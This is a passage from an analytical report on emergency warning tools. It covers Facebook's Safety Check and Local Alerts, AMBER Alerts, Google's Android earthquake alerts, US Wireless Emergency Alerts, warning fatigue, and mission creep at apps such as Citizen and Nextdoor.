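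Facebook defended the activation by saying that a trusted third party had confirmed the incident. Thai police considered prosecuting the company for spreading panic. Digital Trends reported that by the following August, Facebook was working with several response agencies to verify that incidents were real. Such verification wouldn't have prevented the Bangkok alert, since the incident was real. The short descriptions from NC4 that Facebook started adding in 2017 address the failure more directly, if they include how serious an event is.

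Checking the dates of linked articles would also have helped. A rule against articles older than the incident would have removed the BBC story from 2015, but it might have missed Bangkok Informer's recently published account of the old bombing.

### Las Vegas and the crisis page

Facebook meanwhile expanded Safety Check. In early 2017 it launched Community Help, which let people request or offer food and shelter and so gave them something practical to do, unlike the original button. Community Help attracted more than 750,000 posts, comments and messages within a year, according to Devex. Facebook added fundraisers in June 2017. In August it began making Safety Check a permanent feature of the app so that people could look up recent crises at any time (MacRumors, 2017).

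On September 14, Facebook (2017) announced it was putting all of these tools in a new Crisis Response centre, along with more articles, photos and videos from users' public posts. Less than three weeks later, a gunman killed more than 50 people in Las Vegas. Safety Check correctly identified the attack and the city, but its page had a lot of low-quality content.

At 12:30 p.m. the next day, the top story was from a site called MyTVToday.com, with a headline ending in "Funny video, Game Show, Clip hot". The Daily Beast found that users had to scroll past four dubious sites and click "See More" to reach an article from NBC News. Slate (2017) described a link to a blog called "Alt Right News" and an appeal for donations in bitcoin. Fortune (2017) reported that the page also promoted an article by the right-wing site Gateway Pundit that named the wrong man as the killer. Facebook said its security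 operations centre removed the article after a short delay, according to Marketing Dive.

The Charlotte page had the same problem a year earlier, when its top story was a piece from The Blaze calling the protesters terrorists. In both cities, the alert bypassed the competition for attention in News Feed but sent people to a page where any public post could compete. The emergency label probably made these posts seem more credible than they would have in an ordinary feed.

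Limiting the page to a short list of approved news outlets and emergency agencies would have kept most of this off it. That would also have excluded useful eyewitness posts, but those could have gone in a separate, clearly labelled section. The idea was not unusual, since YouTube began prioritizing authoritative sources in news searches that same year.

### Local Alerts

Facebook let public agencies decide when to issue Local Alerts. A fire service or city government writes an ordinary post on its Facebook page and marks it as an alert. In November 2018, Watson Strong's *Connecting People to Local News and Their Communities* announced a test with more than 100 such pages. Each could post up to 35 alerts in any 30 days, and a post could carry the alert label for up to six hours. The label would not affect the post's ranking in News Feed.

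Under these limits, a page could display an alert almost 30% of the time, since 35 labels of six hours each cover 210 of the 720 hours in 30 days. Agencies seem to have been more restrained in practice. During Hurricane Florence, 17 pages posted 73 alerts, or about four each. The six-hour limit also helps when an emergency changes, because an old evacuation order loses its label even if nobody removes it.

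The official instructions leave agencies a lot of discretion. *Facebook Local Alerts Tool Available to Florida Government Pages* (Holland, 2020), an email to Florida officials, asks them to use alerts "sparingly", for information that is urgent, important, actionable, local and relevant to the general public. But it also allows alerts in "less critical situations", and Axios' *Facebook launches alerts for local first responders* lists fog and water-main breaks among possible uses. Facebook said it would vet the agencies, and it did not let elected officials or public figures use the tool.

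By August 2019, more than 350 local governments had taken part, and Facebook was offering the alerts across the country. In a statement quoted by Route Fifty's *Facebook Expands Tool That Lets Local Governments Send Alerts* (2019), it now claimed to "greatly amplify their reach". Facebook may have started to boost the posts in the ranking, but notifications alone would also increase reach. Notifications could also raise a post's ranking indirectly, because people who open it may comment or share, and Facebook's formula rewarded both. The City of Charlotte said that engagement, "especially shares", rose seconds after it applied the label during Hurricane Florence.

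The main weakness of Local Alerts is that they notify only people who live in the area and follow the agency's page, and people who have signed up for local updates. In a hypothetical evacuation zone of 20,000 people, where 14,000 use Facebook and 10% of those users follow the fire service, only 1,400 people, or 7% of residents, would get the notification through the page. Other Facebook users would depend on local sign-ups, shares and the feed's ordinary ranking.

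Young people may be even harder to reach. Smart Cities Dive cites a Pew survey in which 44% of users aged 18 to 29 had deleted the Facebook app from their phones. Facebook seems wise to have always said that the tool does not replace official emergency alerts.

The evidence that Local Alerts work comes mostly from Facebook and its partners. In the company's survey of about 2,000 people who had seen an alert, 73% said it contained information they hadn't seen elsewhere, 43% said they had acted on it, and 80% found it at least somewhat valuable. The survey left out people who should have seen an alert and didn't, and "acted" could mean anything from leaving home to sharing the post. Riverside County, California, said the tool helped it notify more people of a flood evacuation, but Gov1's *Facebook Feature Amplifies Emergency Communications Efforts* gives no numbers.

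Brookings' commentary on Safety Check is more independent, though Facebook is a Brookings donor. The commentary discusses the tool's promise and risks without testing either. Facebook could have run a much better test of Local Alerts. For road closures and other minor events, it could have notified a random half of the followers in the area and compared how many in each half knew about the event. Withholding evacuation notices would be indefensible, but missing a notice about fog is unlikely to hurt anyone.

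In March 2020, Facebook opened Local Alerts to public health agencies for use in the pandemic, and it soon also displayed the alerts at the top of its Covid-19 information centre, as the Montana Association of Counties (2020) told its members. In Australia, Facebook opened the tool to state health, police and central government pages in June 2021, according to B&T's *Facebook Expands Local Alerts To Health, Police And Government Agencies* (2021). Covid outbreaks met most of the official criteria, but they lasted for months, and a constant alert is hard to distinguish from ordinary news.

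### A reserved slot for missing children

Of the three, missing-child alerts are the closest to a hard constraint inside the feed. In January 2015, Facebook announced that it would show Americans AMBER Alerts about abducted children whenever the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children issued one (Vacher, 2015, *Introducing AMBER Alerts on Facebook*). Facebook put each alert in the second slot in the feed, with a photograph and details of the case, but sent no push notification (Frizell, 2015, *Facebook will post Amber Alerts on your news feed*).

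Police choose the area for each alert, and Facebook expected some people to see a few a year and many to see none, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's AMBER alerts for missing children*. An outside authority thus makes the two decisions that are hardest in Safety Check: whether an event is serious and where it matters. The alerts link to an official poster that the National Center keeps up to date, so anyone who clicks gets the latest information even if a friend shared the alert hours earlier.

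People see an alert placed in the feed only if they open the feed. Facebook's engineers said that delivery peaks within about ten minutes. Half of the intended audience has seen the alert after an hour, and nearly everyone has after three. That is fast for a message that doesn't interrupt anyone, but a car carrying a missing child can travel a long way in an hour. Safety Check's notifications can go out to millions of people in 15 minutes.

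In June 2022, Meta brought AMBER Alerts to Instagram and planned to offer them in 25 countries within weeks. According to TechRadar, Instagram uses people's IP addresses, phone locations and profiles to work out who is nearby. The US Justice Department's OJJDP notes that the alerts include a description of the vehicle if police have one. Vacher (2022) called the Facebook version successful in *Launching AMBER Alerts on Instagram to Help Find Missing Children*, and Stuff reported the company's claim that it had helped find hundreds of children.

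Showing a photograph to thousands of people near an abduction plausibly leads to a sighting in some cases. But "helped" is vague, since police also use roadside signs, broadcasters and phone alerts, and may find a child without any of them. A more convincing count would include only cases where someone recognized the child from Facebook and called the police, and would give the number of alerts it took to produce those cases.

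The current state of the older tools is less clear. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Facebook Local Alerts*, last changed in April 2026, lists Local Alerts as active, but this is only weak evidence of how many agencies still use them. According to The Verge Today, Facebook withdrew Nearby Friends in 2022 because few people used it. Unless Facebook has replaced it, Safety Check now has one fewer way to detect that someone has moved away from the city listed on their profile.

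## What evaluations of dedicated warning systems show

Facebook reported how many notifications its alert tools sent and how people felt about them, but little about how often the alerts were late, wrong or missing. Systems built only to warn people are a better comparison. Two of the largest are Android Earthquake Alerts, which Google runs in 98 countries, and Wireless Emergency Alerts, which US authorities send to phones through cell towers. Neither has to compete with other posts in a feed, so their record gives some idea of how hard it is to warn people even without an engagement objective.

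### Five measures of a warning

| Measure | Meaning | For an evacuation order |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of the people in danger for whom the system issues a timely warning | Households in the fire's path that the order covered in time |
| Precision | Share of warnings that are correct | Households under the order that really were in the fire's path |
| Lead time | Time between the warning and the danger | Minutes from the order to the flames |
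| Reach | Share of the intended audience that gets the message | People in the zone whose phones showed the order |
| Protective action | Share of recipients who do something that makes them safer | Households that left |

A good result on one measure can hide a very poor result on another. A system that warns everyone every day will detect every emergency, but almost all of its warnings will be false. If it instead waits until an emergency is certain, it will have high precision but provide no lead time.

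### When a warning is worth sending

Meteorologists and economists have a simple rule for this choice. Suppose a warning costs people C in disruption and avoids a loss of L if the danger is real. If the probability of danger is p, the warning avoids an average loss of pL, so it is worth sending when pL > C, or

p > C / L

In a false alarm, people pay C and avoid no loss. The figures in the following two examples are invented. If getting under a table costs a person the equivalent of $1 and avoids $2,000 of injury in a real earthquake, a warning is worth sending when the chance of an earthquake is above 0.05%. If leaving home for a night costs a household $500 and avoids a loss of $25,000, an evacuation order is worth issuing when the probability is above 2%.

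These thresholds are low, which is fortunate, because even an accurate detector of rare events sends mostly false alarms. Suppose software that scans posts for emergencies catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the posts where nothing is wrong. If one post in 10,000 involves a real emergency, about 99% of the alarms will be false.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
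| Alert | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are correct, a precision of just under 1%. That precision is high enough for telling people to get under a table, but too low for telling them to evacuate.

Requiring a second detector to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If the second is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, the pair catches 98 emergencies and raises about 100 false alarms, so about half the alerts are real. A second detector that relies on the same rumours adds very little, because it tends to make the same mistakes. Waiting for the second detector also takes time, so people can avoid less of the loss.

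The rule also leaves out how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning. If they start ignoring alerts or turning them off, C is larger than that day's inconvenience.

### Millions of phones as one detector

Android Earthquake Alerts applies the idea of agreement between detectors on a much larger scale. A phone contains an accelerometer, the motion sensor used to rotate the screen. When a stationary phone detects a sudden jolt, it sends Google's servers a message with its rough location. One jolt could be a slammed door, so the servers check whether many phones are shaking in the pattern that waves would make as they spread from one source.

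Earthquakes send out fast, mostly harmless waves followed by slower, more destructive ones. An alert travels faster than both. The destructive waves cover about two miles a second, so a warning sent ten seconds after an earthquake starts is too late for anyone within roughly 20 miles. People farther away get more time but usually feel weaker shaking.

Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, evaluated three years of the Android warning system's operation. By March 2024 the system had sent alerts for 1,279 events, three of them false, according to Particle News' *Android phones rival seismometers in global earthquake warning network*. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and another system's alert caused the third by making phones vibrate, according to Timmer (2025) in *How Android phones became an earthquake warning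 system*. In each case, something other than an earthquake shook many phones at once, so agreement among the phones was weaker evidence of an earthquake than usual.

Three mistakes in 1,279 events is a precision of 99.8%, which is extremely good, but precision doesn't measure how many people were warned in time. *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025) reports that more than 1.5 million people answered a survey attached to the alerts between February 2023 and April 2024. About 85% had felt shaking. Only 36% said the alert came before the shaking, while 28% got it during the shaking and 23% afterward.

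### The earthquake that Google underestimated

Counting false alerts also doesn't measure whether a warning was strong enough. Google's "Be Aware" alert, for weak shaking, looks like an ordinary notification. Its "Take Action" alert, for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

At 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck south-east Türkiye. It and a second large earthquake that day killed more than 55,000 people. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake. Another half a million people got a quieter alert, which would not have woken many of them. The software had estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, and a magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9.

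Since the earthquake was real and the system sent alerts, this would count as a correct detection in a tally of events. Google had earlier told the BBC that the system "performed well".

Engineers later changed the software and ran it again on recordings of the earthquake. The revised version generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts, and people could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. This is encouraging, but the engineers tested the software on the same earthquake they had changed it to handle. According to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*, one of the faults was that weaker alerts made phones vibrate, which confused the detection software. The system's output contaminated its data, which is also the basic problem with a recommender that learns from its own campaign.

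Large earthquakes are hard for every warning system because the fault may still be breaking when the first magnitude estimate is due. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* simulated a conventional system on the same events and found that it also underestimated them. But its early estimates were around magnitude 7, far better than Google's 4.9. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024) report in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* that a rival phone network gave some of its users nearly a minute of warning. People must install that network's app, whereas Google's alerts are on by default. So phones could detect the danger, and Google was at least partly responsible for the failure.

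In February 2025, Google warned people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that never happened. Google blamed activity off the coast, apologized and suspended the system in Brazil, according to Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*. The evaluation's total of three false alerts doesn't include this one because that count ends in March 2024.

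### Marmara Ereğlisi

On April 23, 2025, an earthquake of magnitude 6.2 struck under the Sea of Marmara, about 75 km from Istanbul. It was the first big test in Türkiye since Google's corrections. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, divided the region into squares about 20 km across. They compared the time of each square's first alert with the time the shaking arrived, then counted the people living there. If T is the number of people with a timely alert, A the number with a late one, M the number missed and F the number alerted outside the area of shaking, then

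detection rate = T / (T + A + M)

precision = T / (T + A + F)

The paper's abstract reports a detection rate of 90% and a precision of 99%. Both figures are for the quieter alert.

| | Be Aware | Take Action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shaking | Weak | Moderate or stronger |
| People in the area of such shaking | About 40 million | About 8 million |
| Timely alert | 90% | Almost none |
| Late alert | Very few | 1% |
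| No alert of this kind | 9% | 99% |

The alert meant for people in real danger reached almost none of them. Most had already received a Be Aware alert, which in Istanbul arrived about five seconds before the shaking. That alert may have been enough at 12:49 in the afternoon, but Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that it would have woken few people at night, and that judging the system mainly by its Be Aware alerts "obscures critical performance gaps".

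The explanation given is that the software's highest magnitude estimate, 6.04, was slightly too low, which made the Take Action area too small. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The area never extended more than about 37 km from the epicentre, half the distance to Istanbul. It was also larger at an estimated magnitude of 5.62 than at 6.04, presumably because the estimated depth changed too. If a small error in magnitude can cause a system to miss eight million people, the system probably needs a wider margin. By the cost-loss rule, a loud alert to get under a table is worth sending even when strong shaking is fairly unlikely.

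The good results for Be Aware also need qualification. They count everyone who lived in a covered area, with or without an Android phone. About 36 million people lived where the alert was timely and correct, but Google alerted only about 16 million phones. Many people also don't notice shaking as weak as the alert's threshold. To find out where people had felt shaking, the researchers used sources including a survey of people searching Google for earthquake information. Nearly 97% of respondents said they had felt it, but people who felt nothing are much less likely to search.

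Warning time increased with distance from the earthquake. People alerted in time had a median of 56 seconds' warning, but most people within 50 km of it who answered Google's survey said the alert came during or after the shaking. In a separate survey of only 55 people, those warned in advance had felt weaker shaking on average than those warned too late.

### What people did

Mousavi and colleagues analyzed 67,433 answers about what people did after the alert, a number equal to less than 1% of the phones alerted. They classified 46% of the responses as "active", but more than half of these consisted of sharing the alert with someone else. In 21% of responses, people reported following the standard advice to drop to the ground, take cover and hold on. About 18% reported no action, and the rest mostly reported waiting or looking for information.

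Sharing an alert can be useful, particularly shouting to someone in the next room, but it doesn't protect the person sharing it, so 21% is the better figure for protective action. That is still a decent result for a warning that lasts seconds. People who got the alert before the shaking were more likely to respond actively, though the relationship was weak.

A warning can also prompt the wrong action. At least 359 people in Istanbul were injured, mostly from panic rather than falling buildings. Nobody has shown whether the alerts increased or reduced this panic. Mousavi and colleagues note that trying to leave a building during the shaking could make things worse, and call for public education.

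Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, looked beyond Google's survey by collecting 511 posts on X about the Marmara alerts. They used a language model to extract details such as when the alert came and whether the person found it useful. Among the 78 posts that gave the timing, 55% described an alert before the shaking. People treated late alerts as inaccurate, even if the location and magnitude were right. Most of the complaints came from people who expected an alert and never got one.

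The posts cover some people an in-alert survey can't reach, but they are a small, self-selected sample. The researchers searched for a single phrase, "Android Deprem" ("Android earthquake"). When they checked the model's labels by hand, they found that it had mislabelled some posts, including many it had classified as silent notifications.

### Venezuela, June 2026

Venezuela has no national earthquake warning system. On June 24, 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck the country less than a minute apart. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports that Google sent its first warnings about nine seconds after the first earthquake began, and that nearly 1.4 million of the alerts were of the "Take Action" type. One man driving in Caracas got six seconds of warning, while some people farther away got up to two minutes.

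The 1.4 million alerts, compared with 469 loud alerts in Türkiye, suggest that Google's changes improved alerting for very large earthquakes. But calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many people felt strong shaking.

The Venezuelan earthquakes of June 24, 2026 had killed at least 2,295 people by July 3, according to EMSC's *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026), a page from a European earthquake monitoring centre. Mostafa Mousavi, who works for both Google and Harvard, says in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* that the most straightforward evidence is videos in which an alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. The videos are good evidence that some alerts arrived in time, but weaker evidence that the alerts saved lives, because people who got no alert had nothing to film and people who died could not post. Some videos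 show people running outside, which could save someone in a weak building or hurt someone on the stairs.

### Google marks its own work

Google employees wrote most of these evaluations. The company funded the Marmara study and withholds the phone and survey data, citing users' privacy. The study of X posts used Google's Gemini model to judge what people thought of Google's alerts.

The Google employees have published some embarrassing results, including the missing Take Action alerts, so their work isn't just advertising. But outsiders can't easily check it, and the company's figures sometimes differ. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, July 2025), a company article, reports that the first Marmara alert came 8.0 seconds after the earthquake began and that Google sent just over 11 million alerts. Mousavi and colleagues give less than six seconds and more than 16 million. Later analysis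 may explain the difference, but only Google has the data to confirm this.

Google also decides which earthquakes to report on. It had published no data on how the system performed in Myanmar's 2025 earthquake, according to The Decoder's article. The seismologist Harold Tobin told the BBC that transparency about performance is "absolutely critical", and worried that some countries might rely on Google instead of building their own systems.

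### Who gets a Wireless Emergency Alert

Police, fire services, weather forecasters and other authorities write Wireless Emergency Alerts. A gateway run by the federal disaster agency FEMA checks where the messages came from, and phone companies broadcast them from towers to every compatible phone in the area. The phones send nothing back, as The Alerting Authority's *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public?* explains, so the only way to measure reach is to ask people.

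RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) introduces a survey that FEMA commissioned for the nationwide alert test of October 4, 2023. More than 80,000 people answered within hours of the test. About 91% of adults with a working mobile phone said they had received the alert. An industry survey by the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2023) found 92%.

In The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?*, the RAND researchers Rachel Steratore and Andrew Parker write that the more rural the area, the fewer people reported receiving the alert, probably because of weaker networks. People over 65 were the least likely of any age group to report receiving it, and owners of less common phone brands were also less likely to. Some people who didn't report the alert may have received it without recognizing it, since older people were also less likely to have heard of the system. Disability made little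 difference after the researchers accounted for other factors.

The test's 91% reach is higher than most real alerts could achieve, because people can opt out of every kind except national alerts. If 10% of the people the test reached had turned off a certain kind of alert, that kind would reach only about 82%. Younger adults opted out more than older ones. People with subsidized phones reported opting out at almost three times the rate of everyone else, although they were slightly more likely to have received the test. Since their phones apparently work, Steratore suspects that something about the experience of getting alerts leads them to opt out.

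### Two mistakes by official senders

On January 13, 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, which told them to seek shelter and that it was not a drill. A state employee had sent it after mistaking an exercise for a real attack. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no message ready for withdrawing an alert.

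Los Angeles County's wildfire warnings failed badly on both detection and precision within one week in January 2025. On the night of January 7, the county issued its first evacuation order for the worst-hit part of Altadena more than nine hours after the Eaton fire started. On January 9, it sent a message meant for people near the newly started Kenneth fire, telling them to prepare to evacuate, to phones across a county of almost 10 million people, most of them nowhere near the fire. The county corrected the message within about half an hour, but further mistaken alerts followed.

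Official control doesn't prevent false alarms, and Facebook's Safety Check made similar mistakes in Lahore and Bangkok. False alarms from a government may even be more frightening, because people have good reason to believe its alerts. The advantage of official control is that someone is clearly responsible for the message and can withdraw it through the same channel.

The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), identified a potential technical cause of some of the duplicate alerts that added to the confusion during the Los Angeles fires. It found that one phone company gave the same alert different identification numbers on different generations of its network, so a phone moving between generations could treat it as a new alert and sound again.

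The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), adopted in June, sets binding requirements for the cybersecurity of television and radio alerts. Its changes to phone alerts are still proposals, including a single identification number for each alert and more consistent rebroadcasting, so that people who drive into a danger zone also get the message. In 2021, AT&T repeated its alerts every minute, while Verizon repeated them only once.

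The FCC also wants to end some exceptions to its rule on where alerts are delivered. A phone company must send an alert to the whole area an authority chooses and no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it, but older phones and phones with location services off are exempt. Ending these exceptions would reduce irrelevant alerts, though it wouldn't help when the sender targets the wrong area.

### Missing words and missing people

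Even a warning that reaches the right phone at the right time can be useless. Jeannette Sutton, who studies warnings at the University at Albany, told Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (2025) that a good message states its source, the hazard, the location, the time and what to do. Only 8.5% of the wireless alerts that authorities sent between 2012 and 2022 contained all five.

Early alerts had a limit of 90 characters, which explains some of this. The limit is now 360, but many authorities still send the short version. Others use terms that people don't understand. In one study, many people couldn't say whether an "evacuation warning" meant they should leave or get ready to leave.

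AMBER Alerts, for abducted children in serious danger, are harder to evaluate than evacuation orders because their purpose is to get strangers to recognize a car or a face. *Does AMBER Alert "save lives"?*, a 2016 paper by the criminologist Timothy Griffin and colleagues, examined 448 alerts. More than a quarter had helped to recover a child. But those cases looked much like ones in which a child came home safely without the alert's help, so the researchers found little evidence that alerts routinely save lives. They couldn't observe what would have happened without an alert, and a randomized trial that withheld alerts is unlikely. The study is still considerably more informative than Facebook's claim to have helped find hundreds of children.

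States have added more than 40 other named alerts for missing people, according to Sutton, including Silver, Purple, Ebony and Gold Alerts. Each category began with a real case, but the same kind of missing person may prompt a Gold Alert in one state and a differently named alert in another. A driver who gets a "Purple Alert" without an explanation won't know whom to look for. Each new category also means more alerts that most recipients can't act on.

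### Do people get tired of warnings?

Warning fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to warnings, or opt out of them, after receiving too many irrelevant or false ones. Even a small loss of recipients after each false alarm could add up to a large one. In the earlier example, a single detector raised about 101 false alarms for each real emergency. If each false alarm led 0.5% of the remaining recipients to turn alerts off, about 40% would have done so by the time of the emergency. With two detectors and one false alarm per emergency, only 0.5% would have.

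The best-known evidence comes from Texas, which had the highest opt-out rate in RAND's survey. Texas also issues the most AMBER Alerts and routinely sends them statewide, so someone in El Paso may get an alert about a car in Houston, more than 700 miles away. This fits the fatigue theory, but a correlation in one state can't rule out other explanations, such as attitudes to government. Sutton says we don't know whether fatigue is why people opt out. In her research with Michele Wood, the public and emergency managers both attributed fatigue to the relevance, frequency and clarity of alerts.

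The evidence from earthquakes is more reassuring. Stogaitis reports that 79% of people who got an alert and felt nothing still found it very helpful. After the Marmara earthquake, people who felt nothing were somewhat more likely to say they would trust alerts less, but the association was tiny (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Trust was much more strongly associated with the timing of the alert (0.21). Late warnings may therefore damage trust more than unnecessary ones.

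These surveys probably overstate people's tolerance for alerts, since those who are sick of them may have turned them off or may not bother with a questionnaire. An alert for an earthquake that someone doesn't feel is also different from a missing-child alert for a distant city, because the person can hear on the news that the earthquake happened and feel lucky.

On balance, irrelevant and confusing alerts seem a more likely problem than warnings themselves. This would also explain why Watch Duty's founder, who thinks people in an emergency want every update, disagrees with the emergency managers who limit them. People near a fire may want ten messages about it while people 50 miles away want none.

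Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. A stronger test would compare people just inside the edge of an alert area with people just outside it, who should otherwise be similar, and count how many in each group turn alerts off over the next month. Wireless Emergency Alerts can't provide that data because the phones send nothing back, but Google or Facebook presumably could.

### What a feed would need to borrow

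Dedicated warning systems have a fixed purpose. The FCC's order sets three goals for public alerts: notifying people quickly, giving them instructions that protect life and property, and letting officials communicate with them throughout an emergency. The US Geological Survey fairly objected that these goals describe what the system can do, not whether people end up safer. Still, phone companies don't have to weigh an evacuation order against time spent on the phone, whereas Facebook's staff faced that kind of choice whenever a safer ranking reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI), the company's engagement metric.

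Dedicated warning systems also have named senders. FEMA's gateway accepts alerts only from authorized agencies, of which there are more than 2,000, and digitally signs them. A feed shows an account's name, but people often have to work out for themselves whether the account has any authority. Official messages sometimes lose this advantage by omitting the source.

Drills are another difference, but they leave important steps untested. The United States had tested wireless alerts nationally only twice before October 2023, according to The Conversation's *Nationwide test of Wireless Emergency Alert system could test people's patience*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025), it has never sent a national alert in a real emergency, so tests are the only evidence that one would work. Local agencies must show every month that they can operate their software,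 but a message that just repeats the word "test" is enough. Facebook's practice launches for Safety Check had a similar gap. A useful drill would make someone choose an area, write instructions and then withdraw the alert, the steps that went wrong in Hawaii and Los Angeles.

Even dedicated warning systems often don't publish their error rates. In *Emergency Alerting* (2020), GAO, the US government's auditor, asked the FCC to set measurable goals for improvements such as more precise targeting. By January 2026, the FCC still hadn't done so. Google has published more, but it chose when and on what terms. A social media platform could do better than both with data it already has. After each alert or emergency boost, it could report how many people in the danger zone saw the message in time, how many saw it too late, and how many people elsewhere saw it by mistake.

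## How emergency tools and measures widen, turn to growth or lapse

Facebook's Safety Check began with natural disasters and later covered a minor train derailment, and US states added dozens of other missing-person alerts after AMBER Alerts. Both are examples of mission creep, a tool's gradual expansion beyond its original scope, duration, purpose or controllers. A four-part test can help detect it.

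| Part | Question | Possible sign of creep |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which events, places and people does the tool cover? | An app for fires and shootings also reports injured birds |
| Duration | When does it end, and who checks? | A temporary measure is still running two months later, with no end date |
| Purpose | What result is its owner trying to improve? | Managers judge an alert by new sign-ups |
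| Control | Who can start, change or stop it? | A chief executive overrides the written policy |

There are sometimes good reasons to widen an emergency measure or keep it in place. Extending Safety Check from earthquakes to terrorist attacks met a need, because families want to know who is safe after either. Facebook also had a good reason to keep its 2020 limit on recommending new groups, since its software still had trouble classifying them after the election.

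Two questions help show whether a change to an emergency tool is needed or is drift. The first is whether the danger has changed as much as the tool has. The second is whether the company would still make the change if the change drove users away instead of attracting them. Answering either question requires a record of the tool's original purpose, which companies often don't publish.

### Citizen and the wrong man

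Citizen is an app that notifies people in around 50 cities of nearby fires, crashes and crimes. Its staff listen to police radio and write a short summary of each incident. Vice's *FIND THIS FUCK* draws on internal messages, documents and eight sources to reconstruct what the company did when a wildfire started in Pacific Palisades, Los Angeles, one Saturday in May 2021. (This was not the Palisades fire of January 2025.)

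Citizen got a tip that an arsonist had started the fire. The company later said that the tip came from a police sergeant and that emails from residents followed. Andrew Frame, the chief executive, wanted users to catch the suspect before midnight, live on Citizen's new video service, OnAir. He offered $10,000 for information leading to an arrest, then raised the reward to $20,000 and later $30,000. For hours, Citizen named a man and showed his photograph on the broadcast. It sent a notification about the $30,000 reward to 848,816 users in Los Angeles and invited them to join the search.

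One employee pointed out that Citizen's own terms banned posting information that could identify people involved in an incident. Colleagues in that chat ignored the warning. The man Citizen had named was innocent, and after midnight the police arrested someone else.

Frame's messages strongly suggest that the purpose was to gain sign-ups. "The more courage we have, the more signups we will have," he told staff, and he said they should catch a new "bad guy" every day. Sign-ups rose sharply. At one point 40,000 people were watching, and Frame later said that 1.4 million had engaged with the broadcast.

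The hunt also changed who would be harmed by a mistake. A false fire warning from Citizen wastes a little of each recipient's time, but if the app wrongly accuses a man of arson and offers a reward for finding him, he suffers almost all the harm and could be killed. Under the cost-loss rule for warnings, an accusation therefore needs far stronger evidence than a fire alert does. Citizen's evidence for the accusation was weaker, since the fire was certain and the man's guilt rested on tips.

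Citizen had put OnAir to a more defensible use earlier that month, when it broadcast a live search for an autistic boy missing in the Bronx. The two people who found him in a shop and drove him home looked like ordinary users, but they worked for Citizen on a "Street Team" that the company didn't publicly acknowledge. An internal review raised serious privacy and safety concerns, including that viewers had watched a vulnerable child get into a car with apparent strangers. Publicly, Citizen presented the search as a triumph. Frame then saw the fire as a "perfect opportunity" to use OnAir again. Within weeks, its use had widened from finding a lost child, which people nearby can help with, to catching a suspect, which is a job for the police.

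Control also changed. According to notes from a staff meeting the following week, Frame said he had overridden company policy that Saturday evening. A written policy offers little protection if the person most excited about growth can suspend it.

Citizen's history makes its original purpose harder to pin down. It launched in 2016 as Vigilante, with an advertisement in which users rush to stop an attack on a woman. Apple removed the app from its store, and the company relaunched it in 2017 under its present name, advising users to avoid crime rather than fight it. The manhunt wasn't mission creep by the standard of the 2016 advertisement, but the 2017 version seems the fairer baseline because that is the one people signed up to when they installed Citizen for warnings.

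The same pressure affected Citizen on ordinary days. In *Why neighborhood watch app Citizen pushes the limits* (Brand, 2021), Joseph Cox, who reported the story for Vice, said the company timed workers in seconds from the police audio to the notification and counted how many people engaged with it. One source told Vice that staff relaxed their standards when few incidents came in, because a dip in the count looked bad. Users in Los Angeles got alerts about an injured bird and a "crowd gathered".

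Several former employees thought Citizen sent so many notifications to frighten people into buying Protect, a $19.99-a-month service that lets an agent watch over the user through their phone. Citizen denied this and said it showed people only relevant information about their surroundings. Former employees may have grudges, and none of the messages quoted shows a plan to cause anxiety. But Frame himself wrote, "We send so many dumb notifs," so the complaint about volume is well founded.

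Citizen publicly apologized for the manhunt, but internally Frame called it a "massive net win", said investors had "never been more excited", and promised that the next 50 to 100 broadcasts would be heartwarming. The company also said it would show alerts about violence to fewer people and alerts about missing people and reunited pets to more. These changes would make the app more pleasant, but they leave open whether its staff should judge an alert by how many people click on it.

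### Nextdoor's alerts

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, also combines warnings with a business that needs people to come back. In July 2025, it redesigned its app around alerts, local news and recommendations for local businesses. The alerts cover daily weather and traffic as well as power cuts, storms and wildfires, and appear on a map where neighbours can talk to each other and to agencies such as fire departments. Nextdoor offered advertisers "highly engaged local communities" in its announcement of the redesign.

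A decent argument for mixing routine and urgent alerts is that many people install a dedicated fire app only when they can already smell smoke, whereas someone who checks Nextdoor for traffic will already have that app when a fire starts. But routine alerts also give Nextdoor many more reasons to send notifications, each of which can bring someone back to see advertisements.

Nextdoor counts people who use its app or website directly as weekly users. The figures for the quarter before the redesign are calculated from the growth rates it reported a year later.

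| Quarter | Weekly users (millions) | Revenue ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | about 21.8 | about 65 |
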